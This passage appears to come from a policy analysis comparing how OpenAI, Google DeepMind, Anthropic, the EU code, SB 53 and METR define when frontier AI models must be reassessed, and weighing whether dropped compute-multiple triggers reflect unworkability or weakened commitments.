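| OpenAI, 2023: twofold, or a breakthrough | Not without the company's data | Some, as breakthroughs | Measuring effective compute |
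| Google DeepMind, 2024: sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning | Not without the company's data | Yes, within three months | Little, if only active fine-tuning counts |
| OpenAI, 2025: plausible chance of reaching a threshold | For new frontier models, largely; for updates, no | Yes, if someone notices them | Almost nothing |
| Google DeepMind, 2026: first release, then material change | For first releases, largely; for updates, no | Yes, if judged material | A benchmark comparison at most |
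| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Regulators can check the dates; "material" is a judgment | Yes, explicitly | A decision every six months |
| SB 53: new or substantially modified model | Whether a report exists, yes; "substantially" is a judgment | Yes, if substantial | Nothing |
| METR's sample: fixed benchmark limits | Yes, for public models and public benchmarks | Yes | Running the benchmarks |

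A rule that applies to every new frontier model is easy to check, because anyone can see the release and look for the test results. The current rules are much harder to check when a developer updates an existing model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's document doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests, so a reader can't tell from it which scores would matter.

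The EU arrangement addresses much of Anthropic's complaint about the work its original three-month schedule required. At six months, the developer only has to decide whether anything material has changed, and a full reassessment follows only if it has. A developer whose model has not changed might spend a day or two on benchmarks instead of a month on trials. But the arrangement relies on the company to be honest about what is material, whereas a fixed schedule of full tests does not.

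### Unworkable or weakened?

Three developers chose different multiples, and all three gave them up. Regulators, who have no models to release, did not adopt a multiple for reassessment either. This somewhat supports the view that a fixed multiple doesn't work. Anthropic never quite stated that view, but its critics often have to answer it. The regulators' choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI companies took part in the consultations on the EU code.

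Critics can point out that none of the three gave a specific reason for removing its number, and that other promises became weaker too. In 2023 OpenAI said independent third parties would audit its test results. Since 2025 it has promised outside testing of capabilities only when it thinks a deployment warrants it and the testing is available and feasible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That clause is about safeguards, but it shows that competition can affect what a developer is willing to promise.

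However, "weakened generally" is an overstatement. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the 2026 update tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard for misuse risks. Fully assessing every new frontier model at first release is also stricter than Anthropic's 2024 rule, which could exempt a new model that had improved less than fourfold.

A company would drop the effective-compute multiple if it found the measure too noisy to use or the extra tests inconvenient, so the pattern can't settle which explanation is right. If both reasons are about equally likely to lead a company to drop it, the pattern doesn't favor either explanation.

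These three cases are also not independent. OpenAI acknowledges that it adopted reports paralleling Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's first framework cites both companies' policies and thanks METR for its expertise. All three companies faced the same change in technology, as reasoning models made post-training more important. They are also only three of the twelve developers that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts as having published policies.

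Internal records could help distinguish between the two explanations. If a company's own estimates for one model ranged from twofold to eightfold, depending on the datasets, it had good reason to abandon a fourfold trigger. If the estimates agreed closely and repeatedly triggered tests that delayed releases, the critics' explanation would be more convincing. It would also help to know how many full rounds of testing each company ran in the year before it dropped its multiple and in the year after. None of the three companies' frameworks includes these figures.
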